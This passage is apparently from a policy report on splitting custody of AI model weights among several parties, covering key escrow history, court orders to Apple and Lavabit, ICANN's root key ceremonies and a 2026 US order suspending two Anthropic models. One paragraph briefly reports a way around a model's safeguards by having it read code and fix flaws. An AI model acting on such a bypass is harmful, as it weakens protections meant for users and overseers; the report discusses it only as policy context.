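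The cryptographers' association has used Helios for its elections every year since 2010, with one known lockout in about 16 elections, or 6%. With so few elections, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 30%. The trustees were volunteers guarding a result the association could replace, so government custodians with paid staff and backup sites might do much better.

There isn't even a rough figure for how often custodians are compromised. Nobody has published a count of the organizations that hold comparable secrets and have kept intruders out, so the known break-ins can't be turned into a rate. Many compromises probably also remain hidden, because a thief who copies a share leaves the original in place, whereas custodians discover a lost share when they next need it. Vodafone might have taken much longer to find its intruders if their program had not interfered with text messages.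 The public record therefore probably makes loss look more common, relative to theft, than it is.

To measure reliability, custodians would have to report how many shares they held and for how long, including years without failures. They would also need to report every share lost or exposed, when the failure began, when and how they noticed it, and whether the same cause affected other custodians. A record of requests granted and refused would show whether they ever exercised independent judgment. The 1995 draft rules would have required escrow agents to keep a dated log of every request, release, database change and administrator login, but only for auditors' use.

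Current reporting rules for AI fall well short of this. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer that caught a theft before anyone was hurt would not have to report it under this rule, although such cases would be among the most useful for estimating how often custodians fail.

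Even with perfect reporting, one project would need a long time to show that its custodians are reliable. If nine custodians went ten years without losing or exposing a share, those 90 custodian-years would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3.3% a year per custodian. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take the nine custodians about 333 years without a failure, so they would need to combine their records with those of banks, certificate authorities and other institutions that guard valuable keys.

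Failures that affect all the custodians at once are even harder to measure, because nine custodians who share a weakness together provide only one observation a year. Ten years without such a failure would still be consistent with a 26% chance of one in any given year.

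## Whether the law can force custodians to act

Even a custodian who never loses or sells a share may have to surrender it to a court. The consequences depend on what the order requires. A government might order a custodian to hand over a share, refuse to use it, build a new means of access, or keep silent about any of these. The best-known American dispute was over an order to build a new means of access.

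### Apple and the San Bernardino phone

In December 2015 a married couple shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone. His employer, the county, owned the phone and agreed to a search. But nobody knew the passcode, the phone might erase its contents after ten wrong guesses, and Apple had designed it so that the company held no key.

On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to supply software that would let the FBI use a computer to guess an iPhone's passcode. The software would turn off the feature that erased the phone's data after too many wrong guesses and remove the delays between guesses. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possible values, so at about 80 milliseconds per guess, a computer could try them all in under 14 minutes.

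The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to uphold an order making a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. That company already had the necessary lines and equipment. Apple estimated that writing the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Apple argued that Congress had never let courts demand such work, and that forcing engineers to write code violated freedom of speech.

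No appeals court decided who was right. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar demand in a drug case that February, but his ruling did not bind other courts. On March 21, the day before the California hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it announced that it had the data, and dropped the case.

Custodians of a divided key would be in a weaker position than Apple, because they could not say that they had nothing to hand over or that obeying would take weeks of work. They would be more like Lavabit, an American email service with about 400,000 users, which held a key protecting all its customers' connections. In 2013 the FBI obtained orders for the key while investigating one customer. The owner, Ladar Levison, first delivered it as 11 pages of tiny print. The court then fined him $5,000 a day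 until he supplied a usable copy. He did so within days and closed the service at the same time. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014.

### Four kinds of order

Under Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, authorities who have lawfully obtained encrypted data can require someone to disclose the key. Refusing can lead to up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case. The Act's definition of a key includes data that helps make information readable "with or without other keys", which seems to cover a single share.

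The table applies each kind of order to custodians who need six of nine shares.

| Order | Existing example | What a government would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over a share | Lavabit's key | Power over six custodians to unlock the weights |
| Refuse to use a share | The June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models, which barred access | Power over four custodians to keep the weights locked |
| Build or keep a means of access | The San Bernardino order and the British notice to Apple | Power over the developer or the data center's operator |
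| Keep silent | The British notice to Apple | Power over whoever receives one of the other orders |

Unless the custodians answer to different courts, the threshold doesn't help against an order to hand over shares, since one US court could order six American companies to comply.

A government can bypass the custodians by ordering someone else to build a means of access. For example, it could wait until the custodians had unlocked the model for an approved purpose, then order the data center's operator to save a readable copy. The custodians would have broken no rules and might not know the copy existed.

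Secrecy orders make every other order harder to resist. Multi-party custody depends on each custodian hearing of every request, so a custodian under a secrecy order would have to break either the group's rules or the law. American appeals courts have accepted secrecy orders on companies as long as a judge can review them. The British case gives the fullest public account of how such an order works.

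### The British notice to Apple

In the San Bernardino case, Apple had no key to hand over. The British government tried to stop the company from ending up without a key to its customers' online storage as well.

Apple encrypts everything in its storage service, iCloud, but for ordinary accounts it keeps many of the keys and so can obey a warrant. If a customer turns on a setting called Advanced Data Protection, the keys for most data are kept only on the customer's devices.

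On February 7, 2025, the Washington Post reported that the UK government had secretly ordered Apple to maintain access. The order reportedly covered anything stored on iCloud by users anywhere in the world, according to *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a history of the case by Privacy International, a campaign group and one of the claimants. A court filing that August described the same worldwide reach, according to the chronology in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

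The order was a technical capability notice under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. Before giving one, the home secretary must consult the company and consider the likely benefits, the cost and whether compliance is technically feasible. The company must obey the notice and, unless the home secretary permits it, must not reveal that the notice exists. A notice can go to a company abroad and require it to act there. But British courts can enforce it against such a company only if the notice concerns interception warrants or records about communications, such as who contacted whom.

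Later that February Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new customers in Britain. Apple said that ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes, could no longer be end-to-end encrypted there. Another 15 kinds, including saved passwords and health records, would stay end-to-end encrypted, as would the messaging service iMessage. Customers who had already turned the setting on would have to turn it off themselves, because Apple could not do it for them. Apple had still set no deadline for doing so by November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

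Martin concluded that Apple had in effect complied by withdrawing the setting from British users. Customers elsewhere could still use the setting, so withdrawing it in Britain could not have satisfied a demand for their data.

The US government objected to the worldwide demand. President Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. In July 2025 the Financial Times quoted a British official who expected the Home Office to back down because the US vice president was very annoyed. On August 19 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data.

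Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time aimed at British users. Two senior British figures told the newspaper that the US was no longer pressing them to withdraw it. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new order as a second attempt that excluded Americans.

US pressure quickly secured a concession for Americans but left British users without the setting. Governments that hold shares of a model might likewise accept concessions that benefit only themselves. A host that wanted the weights could offer each ally guaranteed access for its armed forces, and some might then stop objecting.

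### What the tribunal decided

Apple challenged the first notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep the existence of the case secret and leave the hearing off the public list. In April 2025 the tribunal refused, and disclosed the parties and the subject of the case (Singh and Johnson, 2025). After the change of order that autumn, it dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. Privacy International, the rights group Liberty and two individuals continued with their own claim, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026.

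Throughout this period, the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny that it had given Apple a notice. In February 2026 Britain's information regulator, the ICO, upheld the department's refusal to tell a member of the public whether it held any information on the subject (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

The tribunal disagreed on November 19, 2026, when Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice and rejected the government's claim that saying so would damage national security. The government's witness had said that ministers and officials "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" that any notice existed. But The Times had attributed its confirmation to Home Office sources, and the judges inferred that the government had authorized briefings to the press. The government had also let Apple brief members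 of the US administration. Crane (2026) summarized the ruling as finding that anyone with even a passing interest in the subject already knew about the notice.

The judges normally defer to the government on national security, but here they examined its evidence closely. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the Home Office said it had investigated the leaks and found no government source, but did not describe the investigation. The Home Office also produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had caused harm.

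This success depended heavily on leaks. If nobody had spoken to the Washington Post, the government could have argued much more persuasively that confirmation would tell its enemies something new. Custodians therefore can't count on a similar ruling to release them from a secrecy order that hasn't leaked.

The proceedings also show that one custodian might learn little about an order given to another. The hearing in September 2026 had three parts. Everyone could attend the first, the campaign groups had to leave for the second, and Apple also had to leave for the third. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for whoever was absent. Two of the three resulting judgments are secret.

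Shortly before the hearing, US Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general, the vice president and their staff, but that British secrecy rules prohibited the company from discussing the matter in further detail with Congress. A foreign secrecy order could likewise prevent a custodian from making required reports to its own parliament.

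The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The notice's contents remain secret for now, and the judges will decide which details to disclose after both sides exchange evidence. Apple argues that the law does not let the government regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. A notice lapses after two years unless the government renews or adds to it, so one given in September 2025 would otherwise lapse in September 2027.

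The hearing matters for model weights because in both Advanced Data Protection and joint custody, a company deliberately gives up an ability that a government might want it to keep. If Britain can require Apple to go on holding keys, a government could claim that an AI developer must stay able to unlock its model alone. It would probably need a new law to impose that requirement, because the British power applies to postal and telecommunications operators, and a foreign ministry that stores one share of a key is neither.

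### Orders to American AI companies

The US government has already shown that it can take a frontier model out of use within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which was on general release, and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the US, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort users by citizenship, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

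Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and said the demonstration had uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Hundreds of millions of people used the product, and Anthropic thought that withdrawing it on such grounds set a standard that would stop nearly all new releases if applied to everyone. It still obeyed the order. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

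No court tested the order. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the company had agreed to security commitments. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the company had changed, particularly about access by foreigners.

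The Forethought plan would be very vulnerable to an order like this one. Eight of its nine founders are foreign countries, so if the model ran in the US, a ban on foreign nationals would shut out nearly all its custodians. Those eight would still hold enough shares to decrypt the weights, but they could run the model only if the encrypted file and enough computers were already outside the US.

Export rules may also prevent custodians from receiving their shares. Under US regulations, sending properly encrypted technology abroad does not generally count as an export, but someone who knowingly sends a decryption key that would release controlled technology needs the same license as for the technology itself. The rules do not mention divided keys. A developer could argue that sending one share releases nothing because one share reveals nothing, while officials could answer that the nine shares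 exist to unlock the model. A January 2025 US rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The Pentagon has put pressure on Anthropic without ordering it to produce anything. After the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, the department designated it a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith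 Freehills Kramer.

The appeals court's reasoning could discourage multi-party custody. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Multi-party custody gives several outsiders even stronger influence, since they can stop the model from starting. A government that applied the same reasoning might refuse to buy any model subject to a foreign veto, and a developer that depended on government contracts would then have good reason to avoid custodians.

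A more general policy exists, but it is not public. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models the framework covered. The voluntary preview that RUSI discussed could last up to 30 days, and developers could work with the government to choose the next recipients. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

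The framework met its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to the headline of Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

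Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer could not take part in both the framework and a plan like Forethought's. Participation in the framework is formally voluntary, but the June directive came ten days after the order, so developers know what the government can do to a company that displeases it.

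### Custodians in several countries

Spreading shares across countries prevents a single court from collecting them. A US judge can fine an American company until it complies, as happened to Levison's, but generally can't order the Dutch or Japanese government to hand anything over, because states are largely immune from one another's courts. To get six shares legally, the US would need five other governments to cooperate.

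The custodian has to be foreign, not just the storage location. In 2013 Microsoft refused to produce emails demanded by a US warrant because it stored them in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed with the company. In 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress changed the law to make communications and cloud companies produce data they control wherever they store it. An American company that stored its share in Dublin should therefore expect little protection from the location.

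Foreign governments are much harder to compel, though the US could pressure them by threatening to withhold intelligence or military aid. The other custodians would not always want a government to resist, however. A government can forbid its own custodian to release a share even when the group has properly approved a request, and four such refusals would lock the model.

None of this protects a running model, because the country that hosts the computers can seize the readable weights without any shares or even a valid legal argument. Moving half the computers abroad, as Forethought suggests, gives a second country the same opportunity. Technical protections such as kill switches or sealed hardware might thwart a seizure, but the host could order the operator to disable them quietly beforehand.

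A treaty could at least make seizure plainly illegal. A 1946 convention makes United Nations property immune from search, requisition and confiscation wherever it is. Nine governments could give the same status to a data center and to the shares of its key. Such immunity usually works because states want the same protection for their own property. It failed in 1979, when Iranian students occupied the US embassy in Tehran with their government's support. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages in May 1980, but Iran held them for another eight months.

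A late release still benefited the detained diplomats, but a government that obeyed an order to return stolen weights could secretly keep a copy.

### Whether the US could demand a deposit of weights

The US might also require every frontier developer to deposit its weights, or a share of the key, with a government-approved custodian. The June order does not require this, and a president would probably need Congress to pass a law to impose it. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ordered him to give them back because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

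Existing laws offer a partial basis for forcing custodians to act. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report on their training and on how they protected the weights. The order did not require them to hand over the weights, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Congress has gone much further before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the US government the owner of all the country's fissionable material, and private companies could not own any until 1964. The 1946 act provided for compensation, which the Constitution requires whenever the government takes private property for public use.

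Three cases suggest when a deposit would count as a taking:

- In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. But a company that gave its data to regulators in order to sell a pesticide, knowing that the law allowed them to disclose it, could not complain when they did.
- In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it made growers set aside. Selling raisins was not a special privilege that the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop.
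- In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), an appeals court in Washington ruled that the government could not demand free copies of a small publisher's books for the Library of Congress, because the publisher got nothing in return.

A court would therefore have to decide whether a frontier model was more like a pesticide or a raisin. A model that could help someone build a weapon seems closer to the pesticide, and Congress could strengthen the comparison by first requiring a license to sell such models. Compensation would also depend on what the custodian could do. A developer could lose much of the model's value if the government were allowed to run its own copy, but would lose far less by handing over one share of a key that is useless without five others.

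Developers might also object that a deposit rule violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The leading case on software dates from the Clipper era. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a license because the law classed encryption as a weapon. He sued in 1995, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the license rules let officials block publication without clear limits or prompt review by a judge.

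*Bernstein v. United States* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests, because the appeals court withdrew its first opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then relaxed the rules, and the case ended without a final appeals ruling. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that the government could still regulate what the code does.

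Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. The Bernstein panel relied on the fact that people can read source code, and it explicitly left open the status of code that only machines read. Weights are billions of numbers, which people don't use to explain ideas to each other. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, made a similar argument in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

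People on the other side can point to what the weights produce. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment should generally protect AI-generated text, partly because users have a right to receive information. If so, a law that stopped people from running a model might restrict speech even if the weights themselves expressed nothing. Courts have not settled this either. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech.

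Whether weights count as speech may matter less for a deposit rule than both sides assume. The government stopped Bernstein from publishing, whereas a developer subject to a deposit rule could still publish or sell its model and would give a confidential copy to a custodian, much as companies give documents to courts and regulators. The speech argument is stronger against a ban on releasing weights or an order to write new software, and Apple used it against such an order in 2016. Even if a court found that a deposit rule affected speech, it might still uphold the rule. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the US affected speech, and unanimously upheld the law on national security grounds.

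Congress could probably require developers to deposit a share of a key if it wrote clear rules and paid fair compensation. It could probably require complete copies too, but it would have to pay much more. Letting the government hold complete copies would also defeat the main purpose of joint custody.

### The ruling or treaty term that would settle most

The British case, due to be heard in 2027, would settle more than any other now before the courts. A ruling that Apple may offer storage it can't open would support any company that wants to give up sole control of something dangerous or private. If the government wins, other governments may copy the British notice, and developers would have to check in each country whether they may divide a key. The case could still end without an answer, much as the San Bernardino dispute did. The tribunal has noted that the government can withdraw or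 settle to keep its policy of secrecy.

The American cases would resolve less. In a rehearing of Anthropic's appeal, the court could decide how far the Pentagon may punish a company for keeping control of its models, but not whether a court may order a custodian to release a share.

Even the British ruling would leave the running model exposed, so a treaty could do more for custody than any of these cases. The most useful term would be a promise by each host country that its courts, police and armed forces will not seize the project's computers, copy the weights or compel any custodian or operator, openly or in secret. The treaty should also say that no secrecy order can stop a custodian from telling the other custodians, because otherwise a host could break its promise without anyone finding out.

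In the US, such a promise would need an act of Congress to be enforceable in court. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that American courts need not enforce a treaty obligation unless the treaty takes effect as domestic law or Congress passes a law to carry it out. A later Congress could repeal that law, but the other founders would see the repeal coming and could refuse to unlock the weights again before it took effect.

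## Why key escrow lost public acceptance

No court ever ruled against Clipper, but using it was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government chose to. The White House then spent several years trying to make escrow more attractive to companies, but gave up by the end of the 1990s.

### What people objected to

NIST asked for comments on the draft standard in July 1993 and received 320. Only two were positive, according to Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a history of the dispute. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) lists how many people and organizations raised each objection. These were the main ones:

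| Objection | Industry organizations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| The government had not explained how the escrow would work | 19 | 213 |
| The cipher was secret | 15 | 193 |
| The system might infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| The government should settle its wider encryption policy first | 8 | 181 |
| American companies would become less competitive abroad | 8 | 28 |
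| The standard might lead to a ban on other encryption | 5 | 200 |
| It met no need that users had | 4 | 17 |
| Criminals were unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 |

The figures for individuals are evidence of how well the Electronic Frontier Foundation organized its supporters, not of what other Americans thought. The group had collected 225 of the comments by email and forwarded them, and more than 80% of the responses from industry and individuals repeated its points. The industry sample is small but probably a better guide. Nearly all of these organizations wanted to know how the escrow would work, while only about a third mentioned foreign competition, which later dominated the dispute.

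NIST changed the standard in response to some technical comments. One commenter asked for access to both sides of a conversation, so NIST required both phones to use the same session key, which meant the police needed only one court order. But NIST would not discuss who should hold the keys. That choice belonged to the attorney general, and the Commerce Department ruled that public consultation about it was "unnecessary".

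Before the program began, FBI director Sessions (1993) advised the White House in *Clipper Encryption* that the method had to be flawless and also "create a strong perception that it is faultless". The government then asked the public to comment on an escrow system without naming the custodians or publishing the cipher.

In March 1994 a CNN/Time poll found that 80% of Americans opposed the Clipper chip. The exact percentage means little, because answers about an unfamiliar device depend heavily on how the interviewer describes it. An electronic petition against Clipper also gathered more than 50,000 signatures, a large number for the time, though people who sign petitions aren't a representative sample of the public.

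Opposition extended well beyond privacy activists. Kehl and colleagues describe a statement by 26 of the largest computer companies, including Apple, IBM and AT&T itself, that questioned whether the plan made economic sense. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's chief lawyer, nevertheless wrote in Wired that one argument against wiretapping came from people who had missed Woodstock because of "too much trig homework" (quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare course reading, 2005).

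### Telephones in storage

Sessions expected the government to buy 9,000 Clipper telephones from AT&T at about $1,000 each. According to the National Research Council, AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 telephones in the product line by early 1996, and the line included models without Clipper. If the government bought all 9,000, all other customers together bought between 1,000 and 6,000. The Clipper-only model went mainly to the government.

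Even the government made little use of AT&T's Clipper telephone security devices. Most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to a photo caption in Blaze's *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. No other company sold a commercial product based on Clipper.

Price helps explain why so few people bought any of these telephones, but not why private buyers avoided the Clipper-only model, since AT&T had quoted the government about the same price with or without Clipper. Buyers could choose a model that contained both Clipper and ordinary ciphers, so they did not need the Clipper-only version to call someone who had it. Sales figures for each model would show how strongly private customers disliked escrow, but the council gave only a total. Some buyers may not have known about the escrow, because AT&T's brochures did not draw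 attention to the chip.

NIST told the Senate that the standard should stay in force whether or not private buyers adopted it, because it protected federal information well. That made sense for a purchasing standard, but it meant giving up the original aim of dominating the market.

Escrow was much more acceptable when the customer chose the custodian. Businesses could already buy encryption products that let an employer recover its staff's files. Walker (1994) testified against Clipper, yet his company, Trusted Information Systems, later developed a commercial escrow system for stored files. The NSA asked suppliers for 750,000 escrowed encryption cards, mostly for the Defense Department's internal messages. In these cases, organizations bought access to their own information, whereas private Clipper customers each paid about $1,000 for encryption that gave the police access to their calls.

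### Export licenses in exchange for spare keys

Until 1996, US law classed encryption as a weapon, and companies could generally export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer, which the NSA could break. Many companies could not afford to make two versions, so they sold the weak one at home as well. The government could therefore offer permission to export stronger encryption in exchange for escrow.

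In 1995, the US government first offered to allow the export of products with 64-bit keys if a government-approved agent held a copy of the key. Under the draft conditions, a product could not encrypt anything until the agent had its key, and could not exchange encrypted messages with a product whose escrow someone had disabled. Customers who bought such a product could not have communicated securely with anyone who used ordinary encryption.

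In 1996 the National Research Council, which had studied encryption policy at Congress's request, recommended instead that there be no law against making, selling or using any form of encryption within the United States, as Kehl and colleagues recount. It also concluded that people could debate the policy sensibly without access to secret information. It favored relaxing export controls gradually rather than abolishing them. The council did not oppose escrow as such, and it suggested that the government try it for its own needs first.

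The administration tried again in July 1996 with a scheme it called key recovery, in which private companies would now hold the spare keys. Officials presented it as help for customers who lost their own keys. That October, Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to build key recovery into later products. This was a real concession, because the existing limit was 40 bits and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values. But each license lasted only six months, and a company that made too little progress could lose it. After the two years, the limit for products without key recovery would return to 40 bits.

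Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, immediately formed the Key Recovery Alliance to develop exportable products. Jarvis and Martin report in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that it grew to more than 50 members. The members' enthusiasm is doubtful. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA, wrote in the New York Times in September 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's whole lives. He later said that some members had wanted to help, while others had joined only because they didn't want to refuse.

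Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems* reports that the alliance broke up in 1999 under pressure from civil rights groups, but it gives no source for this and counts only 30 members. A simpler explanation is that the government had by then stopped requiring key recovery for 56-bit exports, so the members had lost their main reason to belong.

The government also needed other countries to adopt escrow, because otherwise foreign companies could sell encryption without it. It sought support from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 29 mostly wealthy countries. France agreed, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil liberties grounds. The OECD's 1997 principles, reproduced in an outline by the W3C, the web's standards body, said that national policies "may allow lawful access" to keys or readable text. Kehl and colleagues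 call this a statement against escrow, which is too strong, because the OECD left each government free to choose. But the United States had wanted the OECD to recommend escrow. The European Commission was more hostile and warned in October 1997 that people who feared monitoring might stay offline.

The administration began circulating a draft key recovery bill in March 1997, but nobody had introduced it in Congress by June, when Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* reported on the dispute. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said the system would be "designed for electronic commerce", not for the police. But the government still wanted fast, secret access, which businesses did not need.

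The administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export almost any retail encryption product, regardless of key length. The new rules took effect in January 2000.

### Which causes mattered most

The government kept changing the scheme, so we can test some explanations for its failure. Secrecy was a serious objection to Clipper, but it can't explain why the later plans failed, because opposition didn't fade when key recovery allowed companies to use published ciphers.

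The flaw that Blaze published in 1994 also does little to explain why the whole policy ended. Kehl and colleagues call it the "final death blow" to the chip, but officials pursued new forms of escrow for at least three more years, and none of the 11 people whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed called the flaw decisive. It probably hurt Clipper's reputation more than it hurt the policy's chances.

It is harder to tell how much distrust of the custodians contributed to the opposition. Proposals to have private companies hold the keys instead of government agencies did not end it, but that doesn't show that distrust was unimportant. The government would still have approved the companies and could have ordered them to hand over keys, so anyone who distrusted the government had little reason to feel safer.

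The other explanations are that users gained nothing, that they could get encryption without escrow, and that American companies would lose foreign sales. All three applied to every version of the scheme, so their effects can't be separated by timing. They also depend on one another. A German bank that gained nothing from American escrow would buy elsewhere only if someone else sold a good alternative. By June 1993, an industry survey had found 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones.

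Free encryption software was a less important alternative to key escrow than its fame suggests. Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a program for encrypting email and files, in 1991. It spread around the world, but several interviewees remembered it as too difficult for ordinary people. Officials worried more about commercial software. According to The Register's *Remember the Clipper chip?*, Blaze later said that Clipper needed expensive hardware, and that encryption soon moved to software that didn't need it.

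Jarvis and Martin conclude that industry's fear of losing foreign sales was decisive. Their best evidence comes from Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the government's working group on encryption and called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Denning, who had defended Clipper, largely agreed. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, disagreed and credited court rulings and public anger over privacy. But McConnell recalled that his group never treated the court cases, including Bernstein's, as relevant in the policy papers it sent to senior officials.

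These interviews have obvious weaknesses. Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people and interviewed 11, more than 20 years after the events. Two of the 11 had represented the software industry and had a motive to believe their lobbying worked. McConnell's and Denning's accounts are more convincing because they had been on the other side of the debate.

Even so, this evidence shows only that officials believed companies would lose sales. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at the claim. The Economic Strategy Institute estimated in 1998 that export controls would cost the country $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, or at least $7 billion a year. But the US encryption market was worth no more than $1 billion in 1996, according to figures in the W3C outline, so the institute's estimate must have relied heavily on sales of other products that contained encryption.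 The estimate also covered export controls in general, not escrow alone.

Most likely, distrust and secrecy made Clipper unpopular in 1993 and 1994, and commercial pressure ended the wider policy later in the decade. Baker thought privacy groups would probably have lost without Silicon Valley. The companies, in turn, could point out that the public clearly did not want the product.

### A divided key that people accept

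The internet has relied on a jointly guarded key since 2010, with far less controversy. Its domain name system converts names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of this system, lists the organizations that run .org, .com and all other endings. A cryptographic signature on this list lets computers detect forged entries, and the signature ultimately depends on this one key.

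ICANN, the Californian nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of the key in Virginia and California. The key never leaves special devices, which work only with smart cards locked in safe deposit boxes. At each site, seven volunteers hold keys to these boxes, and at least three must take part before anyone can use the devices. Seven other volunteers around the world hold cards for recovering a backup if both sites lose the key, and five of them must take part in the recovery.

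ICANN chose the volunteers from applicants. They could not work for ICANN, the US Commerce Department, or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The first seven backup custodians came from Britain, Burkina Faso, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United States.

Custodians normally meet four times a year for a "key ceremony". They and ICANN's staff follow a published script while a camera streams the event, and ICANN later posts the recordings and logs. They use the root key to approve another key, which Verisign uses for daily work over the next three months. If the custodians stopped coming, that approval would expire. They can therefore limit a key that is in constant use without approving each use.

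ICANN's system for protecting the root key has had failures, though nobody has reported a theft of the key. In February 2020 the lock on a safe in California broke, and ICANN postponed the ceremony for four days until a locksmith could drill it open. Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers from traveling. Several sent their box keys to ICANN's staff, who held the ceremony while the volunteers watched by video, and approved nine months of work instead of three. This kept the system running, but for a time the staff could have used the root key without the volunteers. ICANN explained the change publicly beforehand, and there was little protest.

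ICANN's root key was easier to accept partly because it only signs data. A thief could use it to help send people to false addresses, but not to read their messages. The key protects internet users from forgery without reducing their privacy. The key ceremonies can be public, whereas a wiretap fails if the suspect learns of it. ICANN can also replace the key, as it did in 2018, a year later than planned because some networks did not seem ready.

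The custodians also have less power than their number suggests. ICANN controls the devices, which sit in secure rooms inside another company's data centers. Both sites are in the United States, and an American court could give ICANN orders. Most internet users have never heard of this, so their acceptance may be mostly indifference. Network operators, by contrast, have had to choose whether to check the signatures, and in recent years only about a third of internet users have been on networks that do.

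### Custody of weights

Joint custody of model weights would lack several of the root key's advantages. Replacing a stolen model does not make it harmless, and a readable copy of the weights does not expire as Verisign's approval does. The public would therefore have to trust the custodians, or the inspectors who check that operators delete their copies, much more than it trusts ICANN's volunteers.

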